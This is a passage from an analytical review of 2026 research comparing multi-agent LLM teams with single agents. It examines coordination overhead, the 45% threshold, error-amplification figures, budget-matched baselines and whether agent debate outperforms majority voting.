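Kim and colleagues use two traces to explain the contrast. In the first, an agent has to make a diorite wall in Minecraft. Working alone, it takes three turns to look up the recipe (six blocks of diorite, in a two-by-three pattern), move the blocks into place and craft the wall. A centralised team splits the job between three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. Because the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, only the crafting agent does anything useful, but the other two still use turns and send messages.

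In the second trace, the task is to research a company involved in a merger. A single agent searches the news, then the company's official filings, and uses its remaining turns to follow leads one after another, so its research is too narrow. In the team, separate agents research the news, the filings and the effects on operations in parallel.

The traces make it plausible that team performance depends on whether the parts of a task can proceed separately, but they are only illustrations. Kim and colleagues tried to quantify the idea, without success. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and put the point where teams stop helping at about 0.40. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have nearly the same score (0.407 and 0.419), yet teams did best on Finance-Agent and worst on PlanCraft. The score is also partly based on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so it could not have explained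 those losses independently.

Another explanation for the finance result, which the traces don't rule out, is that most of the gain came from doing more research, with coordination adding the rest. Independent teams, which never exchange messages, still gained 57%, or about 20 points, compared with 28 points for centralised teams. Answers to these questions are scored against expert rubrics, and three reports joined together may cover more of a rubric than one.

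### Turns, overhead and efficiency

Kim and colleagues count a turn as one exchange of reasoning and response, and they measure coordination overhead in extra turns, as a share of the single agent's. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralised team 27.7:

$$\frac{27.7 - 7.2}{7.2} = 2.85 = 285\%$$

Efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. The centralised team succeeded 46.3% of the time and took 3.85 times as many turns, so its efficiency is 0.463/3.85, or 0.120.

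| Architecture | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 |

Only decentralised teams succeeded more often than single agents overall, by 1.1 percentage points, and they took 3.6 times as many turns. The hybrid design, which had the most ways to communicate, did no better than the centralised one. The preprint labels these figures as covering all six benchmarks, but the single agent's 46.6% success rate is exactly its average on the first four. Its average on all six is 45.5%.

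VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* includes the widely reported claim that teams are two to six times less efficient on tasks that need many tools. That range comes from comparing the single agent's efficiency of 0.466 with the team figures in the table, which are averages over all tasks. Only Workbench, with 16 tools, had more than seven, and decentralised teams beat the single agent there.

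The statistical evidence for the tool effect is weak too. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results includes a negative term for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. They interpret it to mean that inefficiency hurts teams more on tasks with many tools. Taken literally, the term means that efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, which would favour teams. It also loses significance after a correction for the small number of benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.205 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

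### Larger teams and mixed models

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. For a team of *n*, Kim and colleagues fitted

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The curve rests on averages for the five architectures, none with more than four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. Topology matters at least as much as size, since three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three decentralised ones took 26.1.

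Larger teams did better in a separate test with up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Other designs may benefit from many more agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents have no assigned jobs, publish messages to a shared store and cite the ones they use. It kept improving up to 128 agents, while the conventional teams it was compared with showed the usual diminishing or negative returns, which the paper attributes to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages.

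Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams that mixed strong and weak models on the web-browsing tasks. Compared with teams that used only the stronger model, centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points lower and decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, but only by two to five points on 100 tasks, which could be chance.

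The preprint gives conflicting figures for one of these results. A team with Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 as workers scored 42%. A chart shows this as a 31% improvement over a team of only Sonnet 4.5, which it lists at 32%. A table of the same experiments implies that the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scored 43%, which would make the mixed team one point worse.

### The 17-fold error figure

The best-known result of this experiment is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The Decoder reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster than with a single agent.

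The figure can't mean that independent teams are wrong 17 times as often. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have an error rate only 1.87 times as high. Kim and colleagues define this ratio separately, as task-level amplification:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here *P* is the success rate. The ratio calculated from the table is 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7/53.4 = 1.01 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues give the range as about 1.1 to 1.3.

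Kim and colleagues describe the 17.2 figure as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. An agent that spends thousands of tokens on a wrong path can raise the figure a great deal without changing the outcome. When Kim and colleagues measured factual errors instead, they found that independent teams made 4.6% more than single agents, and the other three kinds of team made 22.7% fewer on average.

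*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents each do a separate part of a task and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is at most *np*. The whole therefore fails at most *n* times as often as one part. With three workers the limit is 3, and both 17.2 and 4.4 exceed it, which again shows that the figure measures something else. The paper nonetheless cites the two figures as qualitative support for its claim that a central check stops errors from spreading.

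Trace-level amplification did not help predict success in Kim and colleagues' formula either (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, because they gave each architecture a single value for it and used that value on every benchmark. They did the same for overhead, efficiency, message frequency and duplicated work, and five architectures are too few to separate the effects of these five measures and the number of agents.

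The rates of particular errors are more informative about what an orchestrator might do:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Numbers off by more than 5% after repeated rounding or conversion | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
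| Misread messages, conflicting assignments or records out of step | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Centralised teams left out fewer facts and contradicted themselves less, which fits the idea that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. But they also had a few coordination failures and did not complete more tasks overall, so catching mistakes did not make up for the overhead.

The independent arm is a poor test of running agents in parallel, because its aggregator has no voting step that could discard a wrong answer. It has still often been used as evidence against the practice.

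### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The threshold comes from the same fitted formula, which predicts success from the model, the task and the architecture. One term is the number of agents, with a coefficient of 0.040. Another multiplies the number of agents by the single agent's success rate, with a coefficient of −0.236, so extra agents help less as the single agent gets better. The two effects cancel at

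$$P^* = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

Kim and colleagues measure the threshold in standard deviations above the average single-agent score and convert it to about 45%. The average single-agent score was 45.5%, so the threshold is close to the average difficulty of the tasks they chose, and a different set of tasks could change it.

The threshold is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the −0.236 estimate were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

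Kim and colleagues checked the formula in two ways. One check corrects for clustering, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark are not independent. The other corrects for testing 19 terms at once, which makes some chance findings likely.

| Term | Uncorrected p | Corrected for clustering | Corrected for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success rate | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
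| Success rate × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Number of tools | < 0.001 | 0.172 | < 0.001 |
| General capability of the model | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

Only the first term passes both checks. It means that systems do better where a single agent also does well, which would be true even if adding agents always helped. The second term represents saturation, and it passes neither check, so the preprint is wrong to present the first term's result as confirmation that the benefit of teams saturates.

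The journal abstract highlights another effect that survives the correction for clustering (p = 0.030). Architectures with high trace-level amplification lose more where single agents are strong. Independent teams have by far the highest amplification, so this effect may show little more than that joining outputs is a bad idea when one agent would have done well.

### How well the threshold predicts

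The best evidence for the 45% rule is a test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. It was wrong for GPT-5 on SWE-bench, where the single agent scored 65% and the best team scored 70%.

Taking the best of four teams gives the teams four chances to score well by luck, and each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points. With the four teams' average instead, 13 of the 16 predictions are correct. The predictions for all seven pairs at or above 45% are still correct, while three of the nine below 45% are wrong, all on Terminal-Bench. So the advice not to add agents to a strong single agent held up better than the claim that adding them helps a weak one.

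Even the first half needs caution. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the single agent's score is used twice, once as the baseline and once in the gain, which is the team's score minus the baseline. If a single agent and a team are equally good, a lucky run puts the single agent above the threshold and makes the team look worse, while an unlucky run makes the team look better. With 20 tasks, luck alone typically moves a score of 45% by about 11 points.

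The full formula explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues did not use to fit it. A simpler formula with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the coordination measures together add very little. In the January post, which covered four benchmarks, the reported fit was 51.3%.

The formula correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the held-back configurations, an easier task than predicting a score. Those configurations used the same models and benchmarks as the rest. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web-browsing tasks. For all three, the formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

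The simpler 45% rule did better on these models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and its best team added 3 points. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams added 14 points each. This is some evidence that the rule applies beyond the nine original models, all from 2025 or earlier, though the test covered only one kind of task.

### A test with customers in the loop

All six benchmarks give an agent a task and leave it to work. Yang and Shi instead tested the 45% rule on customer service, where an agent has to follow company policy while a simulated customer supplies information bit by bit. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations set in an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and a policy adviser. To keep the comparison fair, Yang and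 Shi limited the tokens the team could write, based on what the single agent had used.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and setting that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

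The evidence is weaker on whether the team's losses grow as the single agent gets stronger. The estimated slope has the expected sign, but its interval ranges from a steep decline to a moderate rise. The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. In the tied case, where the single agent scored close to 45%, switching to the benchmark's usual simulator gave the team a 10-point advantage.

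The team was also seriously handicapped because its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent failed to make about three quarters of the record changes exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. A team with a better-informed orchestrator might lose by less, or even win where it should according to the rule.

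## Multi-agent systems against one agent given the same resources

Kim and colleagues equalised resources only roughly. Other studies from 2026 control one resource, such as thinking tokens, more strictly, or give the single agent several attempts. No study equalises everything, so each result depends partly on which resource the researchers chose to equalise.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent team the same cap on reasoning tokens, which they varied from 100 to 10,000 per question. The questions came from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue and require linking several facts. Four models answered them: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

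The sequential team passed its work along a chain. The subtask team worked on separate parts at the same time. The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic, who all read the full question. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over models and benchmarks.

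| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

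At every budget from 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but at 10,000 tokens it led the role team by only 0.3 points. A team has to divide the budget among its agents, which hurts most when the budget is small. The sequential team was still about four points behind when each worker had plenty of tokens, which suggests it lost something at the handoffs.

With a budget of 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. The accounting may also favour teams here, because the budget excludes the answers that agents write, so a worker can do some of its reasoning in the message it passes on.

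The single agent and the team did not use the same number of tokens, even under the same cap. On MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 when it worked alone, and the sequential team used about twice as many. The team still scored lower, at 28.7% against 33.1%. It considered more people, places and things, and often drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

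The clearest exception is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

Tran and Kiela also tested the prediction that teams do better when a single agent can't make full use of its context. They compared the single agent with the sequential team on inputs damaged in four ways, using Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the team did better at 70%. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead at every level when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

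These results only partly support the prediction. Text with most of its words scrambled is rare in practice. A more common problem is a long document full of related but irrelevant material. The tests with irrelevant sentences come closest to this, and the team never outperformed the single agent on them.

### Against repeated sampling

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design teams of agents automatically, for example by searching over possible workflows or choosing agents for each question. They compared these teams with a majority vote among five samples from one model. The table shows results for GPT-5, with the best-scoring generated team on each benchmark.

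| Benchmark | One answer | Five-sample vote | Best generated team | Team's cost relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.1% | 87.3% | MaAS, 87.0% | 0.8 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 29.9% | 33.9% | MAS-Zero, 38.2% | 11 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9% | 57.1% | DyLAN, 56.0% | 0.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 83.3% | 83.9% | MaAS, 81.6% | 1.9 |

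The other teams mostly did worse, and some cost far more. On BrowseComp-Plus, a system called ADAS scored 67.6% at almost ten times the cost of the vote. The costs include the search for a good design, a one-time expense that a company could spread over many later tasks.

Jwalapuram and colleagues emphasise HLE-Maths as the exception. The gain there did not always require a large budget. With GPT-5, MAS-Orchestra reached 37.6% at 1.3 times the cost of the vote. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5%, compared with 26.2% for a vote that cost about the same.

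Jwalapuram and colleagues' full results contain other exceptions. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by about four points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less. The gap is only seven questions on this test, and the Gemini result comes from a single run. Even so, the paper overstates the vote's advantage by calling it consistently better. The comparison also slightly favours the vote, because they report the best score they observed for it.

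On SWE-bench Lite, whether DyLAN wins depends on the baseline. It beats a single GPT-5 answer by 12 points but loses to the five-sample vote by one point. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for reversals like this in an audit of nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Jwalapuram and colleagues. Five of the nine compare teams with both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons.

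The team beat the greedy pass in 123 of these pairs, but in 53 of them it did not beat the five-sample vote. Only 15 of those 53 advantages over the greedy pass were distinguishable from chance, so most of them were little evidence of a gain to begin with. In the other 70 pairs the team also beat the five-sample vote, but it may have used many more tokens than the five samples did.

To handle such cases, the audit credits a team with a gain only if it beat a baseline that used at least as much of the stated resource. The audit rules out a gain if a baseline did at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource.

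Eight of the nine studies have sampled or budget-matched baselines. Across these eight, teams scored on average 4.2 points lower than the baselines and failed to beat them in 74% of comparisons. In the audit's statistical model of the eight, which treats differences between studies as real, a team would have about 45% accuracy where a single agent has 50%. A new study could plausibly find team accuracy anywhere from 37% to 53%, so a modest advantage for teams remains possible. The ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, put teams two points ahead on average, but it contributes only two comparisons, and the amounts of computing were similar rather than matched.

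The choice of studies limits what can be concluded from these averages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five without a search protocol, and six of the nine are themselves sceptical audits. One study supplies 180 of the 516 team configurations. The experiment by Kim and colleagues contributes only 18 comparisons, all on coding and command-line tasks, so the audit leaves out the financial research tasks where their teams gained most. The audit is good evidence that weak baselines exaggerate gains, but it can't show how often teams help in general.

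Results for one system also depended on who tested it. Ke and colleagues, who introduced the system, reported that it scored 8.9 points above the baselines, but a later audit found it 2.4 points below.

### Limits on steps and on writing

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six published workflows, rebuilt in one framework, with a single agent on ten benchmarks. All seven systems used GPT-4.1 and had the same tools for each benchmark. The underlying agent had the same step limit each time it was called, but a workflow could call it several times, so total tokens varied widely. The table shows accuracy over 3,302 tasks, averaged over three runs.

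| System | Accuracy | Change in points | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | – | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | +3.05 | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | −1.71 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | −1.96 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | −7.33 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | −8.06 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | −8.76 | 0.49 |

ChatEval and LLM-Debate scored lower than the single agent even though they used more tokens, so too little computation doesn't explain their results. The three workflows that trailed the single agent by the most used less than half as many tokens as it did. That may be why they scored lower, and they might do better with a larger budget.

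EvoAgent, which improves its agents' prompts through an evolutionary search, beat the single agent in all three runs. About two thirds of its gain came from one benchmark, BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 94.6%. EvoAgent used a third fewer tokens there than the single agent, so more computation doesn't explain the improvement. Better prompts might explain it, and a single agent could use those too. On the other nine benchmarks combined, EvoAgent's lead was 1.2 points.

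Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ChatEval raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, from 63.1% to 85.3%, using about 14 times as many tokens. On AIME mathematics competition problems, it scored 4.4%, compared with 48.9% for the single agent. A developer choosing a workflow would learn more from a test on the intended task than from the overall ranking.

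Yang and Shi's customer-service study, in which the team lost by 28 points on average, enforced a limit on how much the agents could write in each conversation. The team's limit was four times the 75th-percentile length of the single agent's conversations. The limit excluded text that agents read, because agents read far more than they write in these conversations, and counting it would mostly have penalized the team for repeated instructions.

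Even so, the team ran out of budget in 666 of 1,950 conversations. It succeeded in 768, compared with 1,362 for the single agent, and running out of budget accounts for about three quarters of that gap. The policy adviser was supposed to prevent unauthorised changes to customers' records, but these fell only from 55 to 43, which could be chance. Failures to make a required change rose from 126 to 268.

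Yang and Shi also tested whether planning and reviewing themselves use too many resources. In three of the combinations of model and setting, they had one agent do both in a single context, under the same resource ceiling as the team. This agent beat the team by 24 and 8 points in the two combinations set in the telecoms company, and tied with it in the third. Its performance never differed detectably from that of the ordinary single agent.

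Dividing the work therefore seems to have made the team perform worse, though the test doesn't fully isolate that effect. The single planning agent could see its tool descriptions, while the team's orchestrator could not. Removing the budget ceiling also let the team match the single agent in one of the two telecoms cases, so part of the problem there was that coordination used up the budget.

### Why the studies disagree

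Each way of matching resources leaves out some of the resources used, so the same team of agents can look efficient by one measure and wasteful by another. A step limit, for example, counts a short step and a long one equally. A spending limit covers both the text agents read and the text they write, but how much it buys changes with prices.

Task difficulty also matters, though the 45% rule that Kim and colleagues proposed explains only some of the differences. It fits their BrowseComp-Plus results, where the single agent scored 31.8% and decentralised teams did slightly better. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, the five-sample votes scored between 67% and 84% and beat every generated team.

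On HLE-Maths, the rule predicts gains for all the models, since none scored near 45%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained, but with GPT-4o, which scored just 4.8%, no generated team improved on the five-sample vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that agents need some minimum competence before coordination can help.

Fu and colleagues found something similar on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and using tools. With GPT-4.1, the single agent scored 37.6% and three of the six teams did better. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and all six teams did worse. A low score can come from a capable model on a hard task or a weak model on an ordinary one, and the 45% rule doesn't distinguish between the two. But the evidence for a minimum level comes from only a few models, and the GAIA results are from single runs.

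### Whether specialised roles help

DyLAN combines a general assistant with agents in expert roles chosen to suit the benchmark. For science questions, these are a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist and a cellular biologist. When Jwalapuram and colleagues replaced the experts with more general assistants, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 53.4% with them. The difference is less than two questions on a test of this size, so the expert roles had no visible effect.

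The agents also had little to discuss, because all of them agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. In these cases, DyLAN amounts to sampling one model several times.

Some systems that design workflows automatically stopped using distinct roles. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final workflows from AFlow, which searches for good designs. Half of them ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is essentially self-consistency, though the search had used far more resources than a simple vote. MAS-Orchestra sent most of its GPQA-Diamond and HLE-Maths questions to debating agents, and it used debate slightly more often on GPQA-Diamond, the easier of the two.

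Tran and Kiela's results are slightly more favorable to roles. Their role team scored 38.1% at 1,000 thinking tokens, while the ensemble of agents without roles scored 33.3%. At 10,000 tokens the two were almost equal. The designs also differed in how they produced a final answer, since the role team's final agent combined all the contributions and the ensemble's judge had to choose one answer. Neither design beat the single agent's average at these budgets.

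Role instructions can still be useful. In the ChatDev experiment on software writing, quality clearly fell without them, but both conditions used several agents. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested whether the roles need separate agents by having one model play every role of a workflow in a single conversation. At each step, the program adds the next role's instructions to the conversation history and calls the same model again.

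A single agent that plays each role in turn provably produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents on the same model, under certain conditions. Tools must behave predictably, the choice of the next role may depend only on the visible history, and each role must see the same context as it would in the team. The model must also choose its words the same way in both setups, either deterministically or with the same random numbers.

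A single conversation can also take less computation. Language models store intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that they don't have to reprocess earlier text. Let $L_t$ be the length of the text visible at step $t$, and $\Delta L_t$ the length of the text added since the previous step. If separate agents cannot share the cache, the number of tokens they process grows with $\sum_t L_t$, while for the single conversation it grows with $\sum_t \Delta L_t$. In a ten-step workflow where each step adds 1,000 tokens, separate agents that reread everything process 55,000 tokens and the single conversation processes 10,000.

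This saving depends on the agents sharing most of their context. It shrinks if each agent receives only a short message, an approach many teams use to try to keep out irrelevant material. A single agent that plays the roles one after another also loses any time that parallel work would save.

In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, Xu and colleagues found that a single agent could match workflows whose agents all ran on one model, at lower cost. It also matched an automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this was a pilot study of one design, and one model can't reproduce the different errors and strengths of several. For workflows that use one model, the experiments suggest that a good breakdown of the task can still help when a single agent carries out every step.

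### Whether the tests are unfair to teams

Supporters of multi-agent systems can object that many of these tests involve little work to divide among agents. A science question with four possible answers fits easily into one context window and needs no tools. Jwalapuram and colleagues address this objection with a benchmark designed to suit a team of agents.

Each of its 588 problems contains 30 days of share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, and who could have done so first or last. The calculations for different investors are independent, so agents can do them in parallel.

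The generated teams still gained little. Only three combinations of system and model were significantly better than the five-sample vote, by 4.3 to 6.6 points, and they cost 1.9 to 5 times as much. A team designed by the researchers gained far more with GPT-5, scoring 96.5% compared with 57.0% for the vote, and cost 16% more. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. GPT-4o hardly improved because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors.

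In the expert-built team, one agent turns the problem into a structured form, another extracts the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program runs these steps for all the investors at once and compares the final dates. The single agent had neither this program nor the researchers' breakdown of the problem. A fairer comparison would give it both, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the result as a case of unequal tools.

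It is also unclear how much the team of agents gained from keeping each agent's context short. In one place, Jwalapuram and colleagues describe more than 50,000 tokens of material, but their statistics give an average prompt of about 4,300. If the lower figure is right, long context is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 failed on more than 40% of the problems.

Results on GAIA give the reply some independent support. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis, which separates planning from carrying out each task, scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% and used 28% fewer tokens. The same workflow had scored more than seven points below the single agent on the ten mostly static benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B, though, it scored almost five points below the single agent on GAIA.

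Fu and colleagues also ran Claude Code on GAIA, with GPT-4.1 as the model. Claude Code, which creates agents as a task requires, scored 66.7% and used about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 460,000 for their own single agent. The software around the model differed in many ways, including its execution limits, so creating agents may have contributed little to the improvement.

Engineering around the agents also mattered in a 2025 industrial maintenance contest, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. In one track, entrants could redesign how agents carried out a fixed plan, including by having them work in parallel or collaborate. The strongest entries instead improved how their systems selected responses, handled failures and controlled context. This is weak evidence about architecture, because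 scores on the public tasks did not predict scores on the hidden ones and the contest did not include a single agent for comparison.

Static questions can miss the benefits of dividing work, as the reply says, but interactive tasks don't reliably favour teams either. Every generated team lost to the vote on BrowseComp-Plus, and the customer-service team lost in conversations unlike any static test. The results that favour teams come from tasks with separable parts and a workflow that suits them. None of these comparisons set out to test jobs that are too large for one context window or that need a quick answer, so the reply is harder to assess for those.

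## Experiments on voting and debate between agents

When all the agents in a debate have the same evidence, reading one another's messages can help only by improving their reasoning.

Much of the early evidence for debate came from Du and colleagues, who compared debate with a weak baseline. Debate beat a majority vote by a wide margin on arithmetic, but the vote used only three answers, while the debate used six and had the agents read one another's work.

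Du and colleagues did not test voting on factual knowledge. Debate scored 71.1% on MMLU, compared with 63.9% for a single agent, and 73.8% on writing biographies of computer scientists, compared with 66.0%. They left out voting because individual answers were hard to compare, which is true of biographies but not of MMLU, where each answer is a letter from A to D.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

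In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of voting and debate separately. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks with each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took a vote on the agents' first answers, let the agents debate, and then took another vote. The first vote always takes less computation than the second because it doesn't require the agents to respond to each other.

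| Method | Accuracy, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 74.7% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 71.5% |
| Vote after three rounds | 69.5% |
| Vote after five rounds | 69.1% |

Two rounds of debate seem to add 4.5 points compared with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits this into a 7.6-point gain from voting (calculated before rounding) and a 3.1-point loss from the discussion that followed.

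Nearly all of that loss comes from the two sets of maths problems. Qwen's voting accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, average voting accuracy was almost exactly the same before and after debate, about five points above that of a single answer. So debate did worst on the kind of problem where Du and colleagues had found its largest gain over voting. This is probably because voting with GPT-3.5 barely improved on a single answer, which left plenty of errors for debate to fix. Voting with Qwen had already removed almost all the errors, so debate could do little to improve accuracy but could still reduce it.

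A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave similar results. On school maths problems it scored 75.7% with one answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Choi and colleagues also tested a centralised version of debate, in which one agent combines the others' replies in each round. With the two small models, this version averaged 63.2% after two rounds, almost four points below a single answer, so their statement that debate consistently beats a single agent doesn't hold for it.

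Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little using a model related to Pólya's urn. Each agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and every answer it sees from the group adds another ball of that colour. If all the urns start with 60% of their balls in the right colour, the expected share stays at 60% however long the debate lasts, although the share in any one debate can drift up or down.

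The urn model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it can't show that good arguments are useless. It does fit the data fairly well, since the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if only the counts mattered.

Choi and colleagues also tried to stop agents from losing right answers. When the program locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This requires the answer key, and agents that guessed again until they were right would also improve. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the previous majority, which doesn't require the key, accuracy reached about 76% after two rounds, slightly below the original vote's 76.9%.

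### Debate and voting with similar numbers of tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave voting a token budget closer to debate's, using Llama-3.1-8B and 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five agents that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so a small benefit from debate remains possible.

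In a control condition, each agent read messages about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length as the real ones. These agents scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points less than the agents that read relevant messages. A simple vote on the debaters' first answers would have scored 0.8 points less than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens. Neither difference in score is large enough to rule out chance.

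A "mixture of agents", in which a further model call combines several answers into one, scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

Debate had a much larger effect on how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. All five did so on 41 questions (16.4%) after debating, compared with 6 (2.4%) for five independent samples. A system that refers questions to a person only when its agents disagree would miss all 41 of those errors.

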